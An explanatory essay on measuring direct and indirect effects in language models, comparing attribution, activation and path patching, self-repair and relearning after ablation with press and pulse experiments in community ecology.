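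A network computes a token in a single pass from the first layer to the last, so it has no loops, and every path ends after a limited number of steps. The powers of B in the formula for −A⁻¹ therefore eventually become zero, and the net effect is a finite sum. A loop does appear when the model generates a longer text, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Even for a single token, the sum can have many terms. In each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, a signal that stays at one position can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the neurons or past them. That makes 26 routes per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, through the whole model. Researchers never list them all, but either measure the total by ablation or follow a few paths that seem important.

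Real networks are also not linear, so multiplying and adding effects gives only an approximation. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* defines a direct effect by holding everything between the cause and the outcome constant. No similar step isolates an indirect effect, because no variable can be held constant to block only the direct route. Subtracting the direct effect from the net effect gives the indirect effect in a linear system, but in a nonlinear network the difference also includes any interaction between the routes. The direct effect can also depend on the values at which the researcher holds the other components.

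Researchers use four main tools to separate these effects. The last column shows what each would report about the early head.

| Tool | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | Effect of the early head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | Every component's output | −0.2 |
| Activation patching | The head's output, as every later component receives it | Everything before the head | +0.52 |
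| Path patching | The head's output, as one chosen component receives it | All components off the chosen path | −0.2 directly and +0.72 through the later head |
| Attribution graph | Nothing in the prompt, but learned features replace the neurons | Where each head attends, and the final rescaling | −0.2, and +0.72 only if attention plays no part in it |

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures each component's own term in the answer's logit, u · c, where c is the vector that the component adds at the last position. The researcher runs the model only once and saves c for every component. A careful calculation also divides by the rescaling factor from that run, though published formulas often leave this out.

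The method takes little compute and remains in common use. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each head's contribution to a logit into one term for each token the head attends to, then adds up these terms to compare how two groups of input tokens influence the next token. For a copy suppressor such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, the same calculation shows which earlier word the head is acting on.

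*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied the method to a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Certain heads in the middle layers lower the logits of digits already present in a particular set of rows or columns, and raise the logits of absent digits. Replacing one such head's output with its average raised the logits it was expected to suppress by 1.43 and lowered control logits by 0.17. For a second head, the figures were 1.69 and 0.22. The ablation agrees with the attribution, so later layers do not cancel the suppression. These heads are worth keeping because they suppress digits that would break the rule against repeats in a row or column.

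Direct logit attribution misses every indirect effect, so it would score the early head at only −0.2. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that a component at an earlier position in the text cannot have a direct effect, because its influence has to pass through an attention head to reach the position where the model makes its prediction. A head that gathers essential information early in the prompt therefore scores zero. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied also score very close to zero, because they act by changing the rescaling factor.

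A high score can be misleading too. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examined a head in the first layer of a small four-layer model, where later heads erase much of what this head writes. If the head adds 1.5 to a logit and later heads subtract 1.5, the attribution shows a strong promoter and some strong suppressors, even though their net effect is zero. Removing the first-layer head would leave the later heads with nothing to erase, so the logit would stay about the same.

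To demonstrate the problem, the experimenters constructed four prompts on which the first-layer head seemed to favour the model's top prediction over its second choice. One prompt was "I went to university at Michigan", where the top two continuations were "State" and "University". They then replaced the head's input with its input from 300 examples of unrelated text. A head that was helping to choose between "State" and "University" should have lost its preference. This head's score remained high, while the same replacement greatly changed the scores of the four other heads that ranked highest on those prompts. The paper concludes that the first-layer head did not directly contribute to these predictions, despite its scores.

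Attribution is much more useful when it is run twice, with and without a component. *The Hydra Effect* observes that every change in the logits ultimately arrives through some component's direct effect. Comparing the two runs therefore shows where the net effect comes from. In the table for the early head, the head itself contributes +0.20 to the difference and the later head contributes −0.72, for a total of −0.52. The comparison identifies the later head as the cause without searching through possible paths. With real models, the researcher also has to account for a change in the rescaling factor between runs.

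### Activation patching

Activation patching measures the net effect. It works like the resample ablation described earlier, but researchers usually choose the second prompt to differ from the first in one specific respect:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and save the component's output.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and insert the saved output in place of the component's own.
3. Let all later components respond, and measure the change in the answer's logit.

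Everything before the component stays the same, as do the other heads in its layer. *The Hydra Effect* calls the result the total effect and measures it on the centred logit, which is the token's logit minus the average logit over all tokens. Centring removes any shift that adds the same amount to every logit, since such a shift doesn't change the probabilities.

The second prompt determines which information the patch replaces. Suppose the original sentence ends with John giving a drink to Mary, and the second ends with Paul giving a drink to Mary. A head that copies the name "Mary" produces much the same output on both, so patching it changes almost nothing, even though the model needs such heads to do the task. Changing "Mary" to another name in the second sentence would reveal the head's role. Patching also leaves one component responding to a different text from the rest, so later components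 may receive combinations that no real prompt would produce.

Activation patching would correctly predict that removing the early head makes the model worse, but it would not show why. It would give the same result for a head that directly added 0.52 to the answer's logit. The difference matters if a researcher changes the model. Removing the later head would stop the early head from helping, but a head that added 0.52 directly would still help.

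### Path patching

Path patching changes what one chosen component receives from another. To measure the path from the early head through the later head to the logit, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the original prompt and save every component's output. Save the early head's output on a second prompt as well.
2. Run the original prompt again with the early head's output replaced. Keep the components between the two heads at their saved values, and record what the later head now produces.
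3. Run the original prompt once more, with the early head restored and the later head's output replaced by the recorded one. Measure the change in the logit.

To measure the direct path, the researcher replaces the early head's output and keeps every later component at its saved value, so the change can reach only the final sum. If the researcher removed the early head instead of replacing its output, the change would be +0.2 through the direct path and −0.72 through the later head.

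Direct logit attribution and the direct version of path patching estimate nearly the same quantity, so each can be used to check the other. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared them on neurons in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model completes a two-digit year that must be later than one already in the sentence. The two methods gave the same pattern of effects for each neuron, differing only in magnitude. Patching ten neurons together gave the same result as adding their separate direct effects, so interactions between them did not distort the sum.

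Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components the researcher freezes. In the naming task, Wang and colleagues froze the other heads at their original values but let the neurons respond. The direct effects they measured therefore include paths through neurons, which direct logit attribution would assign to the neurons. Two papers can report different direct effects for the same head just because they froze different components.

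The number of paths is a practical obstacle. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one comes from an earlier layer than the other. The later head in each pair has three separate inputs, which determine what it looks for, which earlier positions match, and what information it takes from them, so there are 28,512 connections between heads, before counting neurons or longer paths. Researchers usually work backwards, starting with the components that have the largest direct effects on the logit and then looking for whatever influences those.

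Distinguishing the three inputs is useful for suppressors because the early head could weaken the later one by changing either which word it attends to or what information it reads from that word. In copy suppression, head 10.7 attends to whatever word the earlier layers are predicting, so an early head that reduced that prediction would mainly change where head 10.7 attends.

Late components have few layers after them through which indirect effects can arise. For instance, about 86% of the rise in loss from ablating head 10.7 was a direct effect. A head in the first few layers has most of the network after it, so its direct effect can be a poor guide to the total effect of removing it.

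### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to map many paths at once. They train a set of features to reproduce what a model's neurons do. For a given prompt, they draw a graph that connects the input tokens, the active features and the model's predictions. A number on each link gives the direct effect of one feature on another. The graph also includes error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

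The method makes these numbers add up by keeping each head's pattern of attention and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. With those fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, and researchers can multiply and add along paths as ecologists do with the community matrix. They even use the same formula to decide which parts of the graph to keep. If W is the matrix of link strengths, the influence along all paths is

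W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

This step uses the absolute value of every link, scaled so that the links entering each feature add up to 1. This finds the features that matter most, but it discards the signs. A feature with a direct effect of −0.2 and an indirect effect of +0.72 would count as just as influential as one with effects of +0.2 and +0.72. Predicting whether a removal helps requires the signed links.

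Fixing the attention patterns causes a larger problem. The graph shows what a head carries from one position to another but not why it attends there. If a feature weakened the later head by drawing its attention elsewhere, the graph would include the direct effect of −0.2 but miss the indirect effect of +0.72, so the predicted net effect would have the wrong sign. Copy suppression is especially prone to this error because it depends on where head 10.7 attends.

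### Checking an indirect path by removing both components

A proposed path needs a test that does not rely on the method that found it. Wootton tested the path analysis by manipulating birds, snails and barnacles independently, and a researcher can do the same with the two heads:

| Removed | Answer's logit | Change from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 1.72 | 0 |
| Later head only | 1.80 | +0.08 |
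| Early head only | 1.20 | −0.52 |
| Both heads | 2.00 | +0.28 |

When the later head is present, removing the early head lowers the logit by 0.52. When the later head is already gone, removing the early head raises the logit by 0.20, which is its direct effect with the sign reversed. The difference of 0.72 is the effect that passes through the later head. If removing the later head did not change the early head's effect, the proposed path would be wrong. If the later head accounted for only part of the 0.72, the early head would also be acting through other components.

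## Brief and lasting removals: pulse and press perturbations

In the example with the predator and its two prey, the predator's direct effect on prey 2 is −0.2 but its net effect is +0.52, so the result of an experiment depends on when the ecologist counts. *Perturbation Experiments in Community Ecology* (Bender, Case and Gilpin, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of experiment by how long the disturbance lasts. In a pulse perturbation, the ecologist changes the number of one species once and then lets the community return towards its old state. In a press perturbation, the ecologist maintains the change, often by keeping a species out completely, until the other species settle at new numbers. Paine's experiment was a press because he kept the starfish off the rock, although he published before the community had settled.

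The early response to a pulse shows direct interactions. Just after the ecologist adds predators, the numbers of every other species are unchanged, so any change in the growth of prey 2 must come from the predators. The response to a press, measured after the populations have settled, combines direct and indirect effects because all the species have adjusted to one another by then.

### The predator example over time

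Suppose the ecologist holds the predator exactly one unit above its old number from time 0. Prey 3, the stronger competitor, falls gradually:

n₃(t) = −0.9(1 − e^(−t))

One unit of t is the time a population in this example takes to cover about 63% of the distance to a new level. The growth rate of prey 2 changes by −0.2 because of the predator, by +0.8 × 0.9(1 − e^(−t)) because of the decline of prey 3, and by −n₂ because of its own crowding:

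dn₂/dt = −0.2 + 0.72(1 − e^(−t)) − n₂

The solution that starts from zero is

n₂(t) = 0.52(1 − e^(−t)) − 0.72te^(−t)

For a pulse, the ecologist adds one unit of predators at time 0 and does nothing more. The number of extra predators decays as e^(−t), and prey 2 changes by (0.36t² − 0.2t)e^(−t). The table gives the change in prey 2 for both experiments, and for a press in the opposite direction.

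| Time | Predator held one unit higher | Predator raised once | Predator held one unit lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 1 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.14 | −0.25 |
| 5 | +0.49 | +0.05 | −0.49 |
| In the end | +0.52 | 0 | −0.52 |

The last column corresponds to removing some of the predators. Prey 2 first rises slightly, then falls as prey 3 recovers and crowds it out. The change in prey 2 becomes negative at about t = 0.62, so an ecologist who stopped at t = 0.25 would report that the predator harms prey 2, while one who stopped at t = 1 would report that it helps.

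The pulse and the press both start with a slope of −0.2, the direct effect. Measuring early therefore matters more than the type of experiment, but it is difficult. Dividing the change in the first column by the time elapsed gives −0.10 at t = 0.25, half the direct effect, because prey 3 has already begun to decline. At t = 0.05 the estimate improves to −0.18, but prey 2 has changed by less than 0.01 units, which an ecologist counting animals would probably miss.

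A press is equivalent to a long series of pulses, as Higashi and Nakajima (1995) show in *Indirect Effects in Ecological Interaction Networks*. If an ecologist releases predators at a steady rate, each small release starts its own pulse, and the community's state at any moment is the sum of pulses of different ages. The area under the pulse curve for prey 2 therefore equals the final effect of the press, 0.52. Higashi and Nakajima give the example of a farmer who attacks a crop pest. The pest declines at first, but then its predators have less to eat and the surviving pests have more, so the pest partly recovers.

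### Species that ecologists lump together or leave out

Ecologists can also calculate direct effects from presses alone. They press each species in turn, record the final changes in a table S, and calculate A = −S⁻¹, which reverses the formula for net effects. Bender, Case and Gilpin warn that press experiments need particular caution when the ecologist lumps several species together or ignores others.

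In the example, if an ecologist doesn't know about prey 3 and presses only the predator and prey 2, inverting the resulting two-by-two table gives a direct effect of the predator on prey 2 of +0.52, when the true value is −0.2. The ecologist would conclude that the predator feeds or shelters an animal that it eats. If the ecologist instead counted both prey together, pressing the predator would change the total by 0.52 − 0.9 = −0.38, which would hide the rise in prey 2. Ignoring prey 3 doesn't distort an early measurement of prey 2 in this way, because prey 3 has not yet had time to change.

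Researchers lump components together when they ablate a whole layer, and ignore components when they trace only a few heads. Path patching holds all other components at their saved values, which keeps the ignored ones from distorting a direct effect, even if the researcher doesn't know what those components do.

### How long ecologists have to wait

In *Detection of direct versus indirect effects* (1997), a survey of seashore experiments, Menge found that indirect effects appeared at the same time as direct ones or shortly afterwards. Ecologists might expect indirect effects to appear much later, and to be missing from short experiments, because they pass through at least one other species. On average, most effects of both kinds became statistically significant within the first 20 to 40% of an experiment. After the last indirect effect appeared, there was usually no further change for another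 20 to 60% of the experiment. Longer experiments did not reveal more indirect effects per species or longer chains of interaction.

These percentages depend on when each ecologist stopped, because the survey could not include effects that would have appeared later. The quiet periods suggest that few later effects were missed, at least on seashores. But in the desert near Portal, Arizona, a quiet period of almost 20 years ended abruptly.

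Since 1977, ecologists at Portal have kept kangaroo rats out of some of their 24 fenced plots, each 50 metres square. Small holes in the fences admit other rodents but keep out kangaroo rats, which are larger and dominate the other seed-eaters. Control plots have larger holes. The vegetation changed slowly. After 12 years without kangaroo rats, tall grasses were about three times as dense, and rodents typical of grassland had moved in. Heske, Brown and Guo (1993) found that a tall annual grass and a perennial bunchgrass had both increased by 1990, probably because fewer animals were digging up the soil and eating large seeds. They note that the site lies between desert scrub and grassland, so small changes may affect its plants unusually strongly.

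The other rodents took even longer to make up for the missing kangaroo rats. Ernest and Brown (2001), in *Delayed compensation for missing keystone species by colonization*, report that for almost 20 years the rodents already at the site were unable to use the food that the kangaroo rats had left. Then, in the mid-1990s, a species of pocket mouse colonized the site and used most of that food.

Diaz and Ernest (2022), in *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, followed the experiment until 2020. They estimated each captured animal's energy use from its weight and calculated compensation as

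(S₋ − S₊) / K

S₋ is the energy used by the smaller seed-eating rodents on plots without kangaroo rats, S₊ is the energy they used on plots with kangaroo rats, and K is the energy used by kangaroo rats on the control plots. A value of 100% would mean that the smaller rodents had taken over all of the kangaroo rats' energy use.

| Period | Compensation | Energy use by all rodents, as a share of the control plots' | Kangaroo rats' share of energy use on control plots |
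|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1997 | 18% | 30% | 92% |
| 1997–2010 | 58% | 71% | about 70% |
| 2010–2020 | 28% | 50% | about 70% |

Compensation fell after 2010 because the pocket mouse became scarce and no other species replaced it. The mouse prefers shrubbier ground than kangaroo rats do, and severe droughts followed its decline. Diaz and Ernest found no statistically significant difference in compensation between the first and last periods, yet total energy use on the removal plots stayed higher than in the first period. Kangaroo rats had become less important on the control plots, so removing them had less effect. The same press therefore produced three different results in three decades, and none of them was a final equilibrium.

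A removal in Australia followed the pattern in the example more closely. Moseby, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Exclusion of invasive predators triggers succession, competition and habitat diversification*, compared small mammals inside and outside a fenced desert reserve for 26 years. Managers had cleared the reserve of cats, foxes and rabbits. Between two and nine years after the reserve was set up, captures of Bolam's mouse, which weighs about 12 grams, were up to 15 times as high inside the fence as outside. Two larger rodents then became common, and captures of Bolam's mouse fell back to the level outside. Moseby and colleagues conclude that the larger rodents outcompeted it, though the removal of rabbits may also have contributed. Unlike prey 2 in the example, Bolam's mouse did not fall below its level outside the fence.

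Ending a press does not immediately restore the old community. In 2015 the Portal team opened some of its removal plots to all rodents. Christensen, Simpson and Ernest (2019), in *Established rodent community delays recovery of dominant competitor following experimental disturbance*, found that kangaroo rats reached normal numbers within about three months on plots that had previously excluded every rodent. On plots where smaller rodents had been living, recovery took about two years. The smaller rodents declined to normal numbers within a few months, so direct competition probably did not cause the delay. Vegetation also differed only slightly, and the cause remains unclear.

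### A proposal for language models

Pulse and press have no agreed meaning for language models. The scheme proposed below is based on what can still change after the ablation.

| Ablation | Closest equivalent | What can respond |
|---|---|---|
| At one token, after which the researcher restores the component | Pulse | Later components, then the rest of the text |
| At every token of a long answer | Press | The same, while the model also reads text that it wrote without the component |
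| During further training | A longer press | The weights of the remaining components |

Neither "pulse" nor "press" fits a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, very well, because a forward pass has no equilibrium to reach. Populations reach equilibrium because each species keeps responding to the others until all growth rates are zero. In a forward pass, each layer runs only once, so a head's output doesn't change after it is computed.

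The order of the layers resembles a short sequence of events. In the example of the two heads, suppose a researcher ablates the early head and calculates the answer's logit from the residual stream after each layer. Compared with the intact model, the logit is 0.20 higher just after the early head's layer and 0.52 lower after the later head's layer. Like prey 2 after a removal, it first rises and then falls. But the sequence ends when the network has no more layers, and each layer has its own weights, whereas a community follows much the same rules from one day to the next. Doubling the number of layers would therefore not be equivalent to observing the same model for twice as long.

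### Ablation at one token

The effects of ablating a component for one token can persist after the component is restored. If the model produced a different token, that token stays in the text. Even if the token is the same, later tokens attend to information the model computed at that position while the component was off. A researcher can separate these effects by inserting the intact model's token after the ablation and measuring what still differs.

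In a community, a pulse usually fades as the populations return to their old numbers, but a changed word in a model's reasoning persists. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models that write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning that begins with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be much longer than reasoning that begins with "To" or "First". The team replaced only the first word in existing pieces of reasoning, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue.

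In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing an opening "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the remaining reasoning on school mathematics problems from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the edit had not simply disrupted the model's reasoning. Changing a short opening to "Okay" lengthened the remainder from 48 tokens to 510. The same change in a 7-billion-parameter model lengthened it only from 43 tokens to 75.

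Liu and colleagues then compared the model's predictions at each later position under two different openings to find where the first word still mattered. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69 to 82% of the total difference. When they stopped the model from attending to the first word at sensitive positions, the difference in output length between two openings shrank by 51 to 96%. The first word has a lasting effect partly because the model keeps attending to it. In that respect, changing a single word acts like a press, because the changed word remains available at every later step.

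The experiment changed a word directly rather than by ablating a component. It implies that a one-token ablation can have lasting effects if it changes an influential word, while many other ablations may have almost none. A test that stops at the next token cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Ablation throughout an answer

Ablating a component throughout an answer affects every token directly and also changes the earlier output that later tokens depend on. *LayerCake* (2025) compared intervening only on concept words in the question with continuing the intervention through the generated text. It concluded that a model's false statements arise partly from how it interprets the question and partly from attending to its own earlier output.

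To measure how much of an ablation's effect comes through the altered text, a researcher could have the intact and ablated models each write the first half of an answer, then have each model finish both halves. Suppose the final answers are correct at these rates:

| | Intact model finishes | Ablated model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact model wrote the first half** | 80% | 78% |
| **Ablated model wrote the first half** | 60% | 55% |

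The ablation lowers accuracy by 25 points. Switching the component off only for the second half lowers it by 2 points, and starting from the ablated model's text lowers it by 20. The remaining 3 points appear only when both changes are present. A researcher who tested the ablated model only on text written by the intact model would miss most of the harm here. The intact model has to process the ablated model's text from scratch to read it without the ablation's other effects.

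A model can also recover partway through an answer while the disturbance continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models with learned features unrelated to the question, adding a feature's direction to the residual stream at every generated token. In one case they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model first wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. Without steering, the models made no such restarts in 7,892 trials.

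Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, while four smaller models did so in less than 1%. These figures exclude cases where the model returned to the subject without announcing it. They also depend on steering strength, since weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced incoherent text.

Most of the restarts seem to be a response to the off-topic text itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with only 2 to 3% with steering still on. Having relevant text to continue from explained only about half of the improvement after a restart. With steering on in both cases, the model's subsequent text improved 2.1 times as much when it had restarted by itself as when the researchers supplied an on-topic passage of the same length.

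Steering adds something to the residual stream and ablation removes something, so an ablated model may recover more or less often than a steered one. But the results show that an effect measured on the first few sentences may not last for the whole answer. The effect may not settle even in a long answer, because the text keeps growing and earlier words remain in it. The answer may end while the effect is still changing. Instead of waiting for equilibrium, researchers can measure the effect at several lengths, such as 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens, and report whether it has levelled off.

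### Ablation followed by training

When a model is trained after an ablation, its remaining weights can change in response, which doesn't happen in an ordinary ablation. Setting some weights to zero once and then training the whole model is a pulse. Keeping them at zero throughout training is a press, because the model has to adapt without them.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested small models trained to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score for labelling all names fell from 0.937 to 0.034. The score recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

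Lo and colleagues tracked the concept in the zeroed neurons during retraining, so those neurons could apparently learn again, which makes the removal a pulse. The concept also moved towards earlier layers, and the neurons that acquired it had often responded to similar words before. The retraining data contained labelled place names, which makes the recovery less surprising. The effect of the removal also varied between models. In DistilGPT2, zeroing the selected half of the neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while zeroing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

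A stricter comparison is between a model that has lost an ability and one that never learned it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) made this comparison with models that predict chess moves, testing their ability to respond to check, when a player must make a move that leaves the king safe. Some models were never trained on what to play in check, although such moves remained in the games they read. Others learned the skill and then lost it because the researchers stopped training them on it, adjusted their weights to make the right moves less likely (gradient ascent), or disrupted their internal representation of it.

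Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training. Models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as those that had lost it, even when both started with the same probability of making a legal move. When they restored only a tenth of the training on positions in check, 51 of 52 models that had lost the skill reached the required level, compared with 5 of 13 that had never learned it. Half of the 51 were already at that level when that training resumed. The removals had therefore lowered the score without fully undoing the earlier learning.

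Some of the lost skill returned even when Marosi and Antal resumed training only on positions that were not in check. Within 12 steps, the models that had undergone gradient ascent gave 81 to 91% of the relevant probability to safe moves. Models that had never learned the skill improved by less than 3 percentage points. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models trained to forget particular content similarly tend to recover it after training on separate, harmless data.

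The size of the advantage varied. In models of chemical formulas written as text, models that had never learned a skill needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had lost it. In web-text models with 300 million parameters, the ratio for subject-verb agreement ranged from 0.8 to 2.7, but the removals in those models had not lowered the skill to the level of a model that had never learned it.

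Even models that had never learned the chess skill acquired it quickly once training on it began. After their original training, they needed at most 0.78% of the tokens a new model needed, or up to 7.5% counting a short warm-up without the missing moves. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn an invented rule of equal difficulty as to learn the real one, so they had already learned something relevant from the rest of the games. In the test closest to an ablation, Marosi and Antal removed eight directions that linked attacked squares to the king's moves, which raised the number of tokens needed by only 2.9% compared with removing random directions.

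During training, what remains in these models after the removal speeds up the return of the missing skill, whereas at Portal the rodents already living on a plot delayed the return of kangaroo rats.

How much of a skill remains depends partly on how long the training that suppresses it lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the other half, but they could still interpret it, and their internal representations hardly changed. This ability and the representations faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

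Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how the weights move. Each training step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If successive steps go in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps, so the time needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the steps vary at random, they partly cancel and the weight typically moves only about η√t, so the time needed is proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time needed to suppress the behaviour but quadruple the time needed to lose the representation. Experiments with three learning rates matched this prediction. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values could preserve the representations without slowing the loss of the behaviour.

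The team found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model had stopped writing French well before step 100 of the English-only training, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about step 100. If French text returned to the training data before that point, the model recovered the language immediately. If it returned later, the model relearned French much less well. Larger models that write code showed the same separation only in some cases.

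Two other studies of forgetting are consistent with this account. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal vectors before and after training it to forget something. The vectors stayed almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged only near the output, so most of the processing was still in place. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that retraining recovered only part of what a model had lost, and the shortfall was larger when the researchers had removed more.

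These experiments show that a result measured with fixed weights may not survive further training. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, for example, lowers the loss on ordinary text, so if it were deleted, training on such text would favour changes that let other components perform its function. The experiments do not show how quickly a model would rebuild a single interfering head, because they removed useful skills, mostly by changing many weights. A researcher who deletes a head and then trains the model should repeat the original test afterwards and compare the result with that of an intact model given the same training.

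## How other components hide or reverse the effect of a removal

When a model loses a component, the outputs of later components can change in ways that make up for the loss, without any further training. These changes can cancel most of the component's direct effect, which makes an important head look unimportant. They can also outweigh the direct effect, so removing a head that directly lowers the right answer's logit can make the model worse.

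### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy "Mary" to the output in the naming task, other heads began to copy the name instead. They called these heads backup name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the same heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so the term "backup" is slightly misleading. The backups also start copying on the naming task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same signal. In the intact model, the name movers probably act on it first and leave the backups nothing to do.

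*The Hydra Effect* describes compensation between whole layers. The researchers tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of all the attention heads in one layer with the same heads' output on other prompts. They then compared how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top prediction with and without this ablation.

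Later layers made up for the loss in two ways. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did after layer 18 was ablated. Late neurons, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to a logit and late neurons respond by subtracting 0.4. If ablating the layer stops that subtraction and causes another layer to add 0.3 more, the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

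In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, though this figure doesn't measure how much of the loss was restored. By that depth, almost all the compensation came from neurons that lowered the top prediction less than they had before the removal.

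Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout but still compensates for removed components, so dropout cannot be the only cause. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would favour models that can cope with the loss.

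### How much of a head's effect returns

Rushing and Nanda measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They call it self-repair and define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is the remaining 0.3, or 60% of the expected drop.

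For a suppressor, the signs reverse. If a head subtracts 0.5 from the right token's logit but removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3. Compensation can therefore hide the benefit of removing a harmful head as well as the damage from removing a useful one.

In every model they tested, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but on average the rest of the model compensated for only part of a head's removal. Removing a head in the early layers often did damage beyond the loss of its direct effect, because later heads and neurons depended on its output.

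The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, the change in the logit after its removal was not clearly related to that effect. On some tokens, the compensation was larger than the head's lost contribution, so removing a head that had been raising the right token's logit raised that logit further. A better prediction after a removal therefore doesn't prove that the head was suppressing the right answer.

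### Self-repair through normalisation

Some self-repair involves no other head or neuron, only s, the number by which the model divides the residual stream before computing its logits. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, s′, and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head whose output goes straight to the final sum,

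change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

If the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and s/s′ is 1.02 after the removal, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

Rescaling restores much less of the model's preference for the right token than of that token's logit. If a rival token has a logit of 14 and the head contributes nothing to it, rescaling raises the rival's logit to 14.28. The right token's logit falls from 15 to 14.79, so its lead shrinks from 1.00 to 0.51. Measuring the difference between the two logits would therefore capture almost all of the head's effect, while measuring only the right token's logit would capture less than half.

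How often the divisor shrinks depends on the ablation method. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, on 99% when they used an average, and on all of them when they used zeros. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value.

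They estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, but the percentage they calculated is a share of the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 regains 0.15 through rescaling and 0.15 through other components, rescaling has restored 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair. They also counted shares below zero as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%, because a few tokens with tiny direct effects would otherwise have dominated the average. They treat the figure as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise measurement.

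### Suppressors with nothing left to suppress

A suppressor can also cause self-repair by suppressing less. Copy suppressors lower the logit of a word the model is already predicting, so removing the head that predicts the word leaves them little to suppress. Suppose a copying head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressor responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the copying head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no backup head has taken over.

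The order of removal then changes what each head appears to do. If the researcher removes the suppressor first, the logit rises by 0.7, and removing the copying head afterwards lowers it by the full 1.0. If the researcher removes the copying head first, removing the suppressor afterwards has no effect.

Neurons can also compensate for a removed attention head. Rushing and Nanda removed a late head from Llama-7B and examined the final layer's 11,008 neurons on the tokens where the head mattered most. On more than 40% of those tokens, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensated most differed between texts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. Researchers therefore can't prevent this compensation by switching off a short, fixed list of neurons.

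Later layers also partly cancel the output of earlier ones in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The cosine between them averaged about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, this means that the second cancels a fifth of the first.

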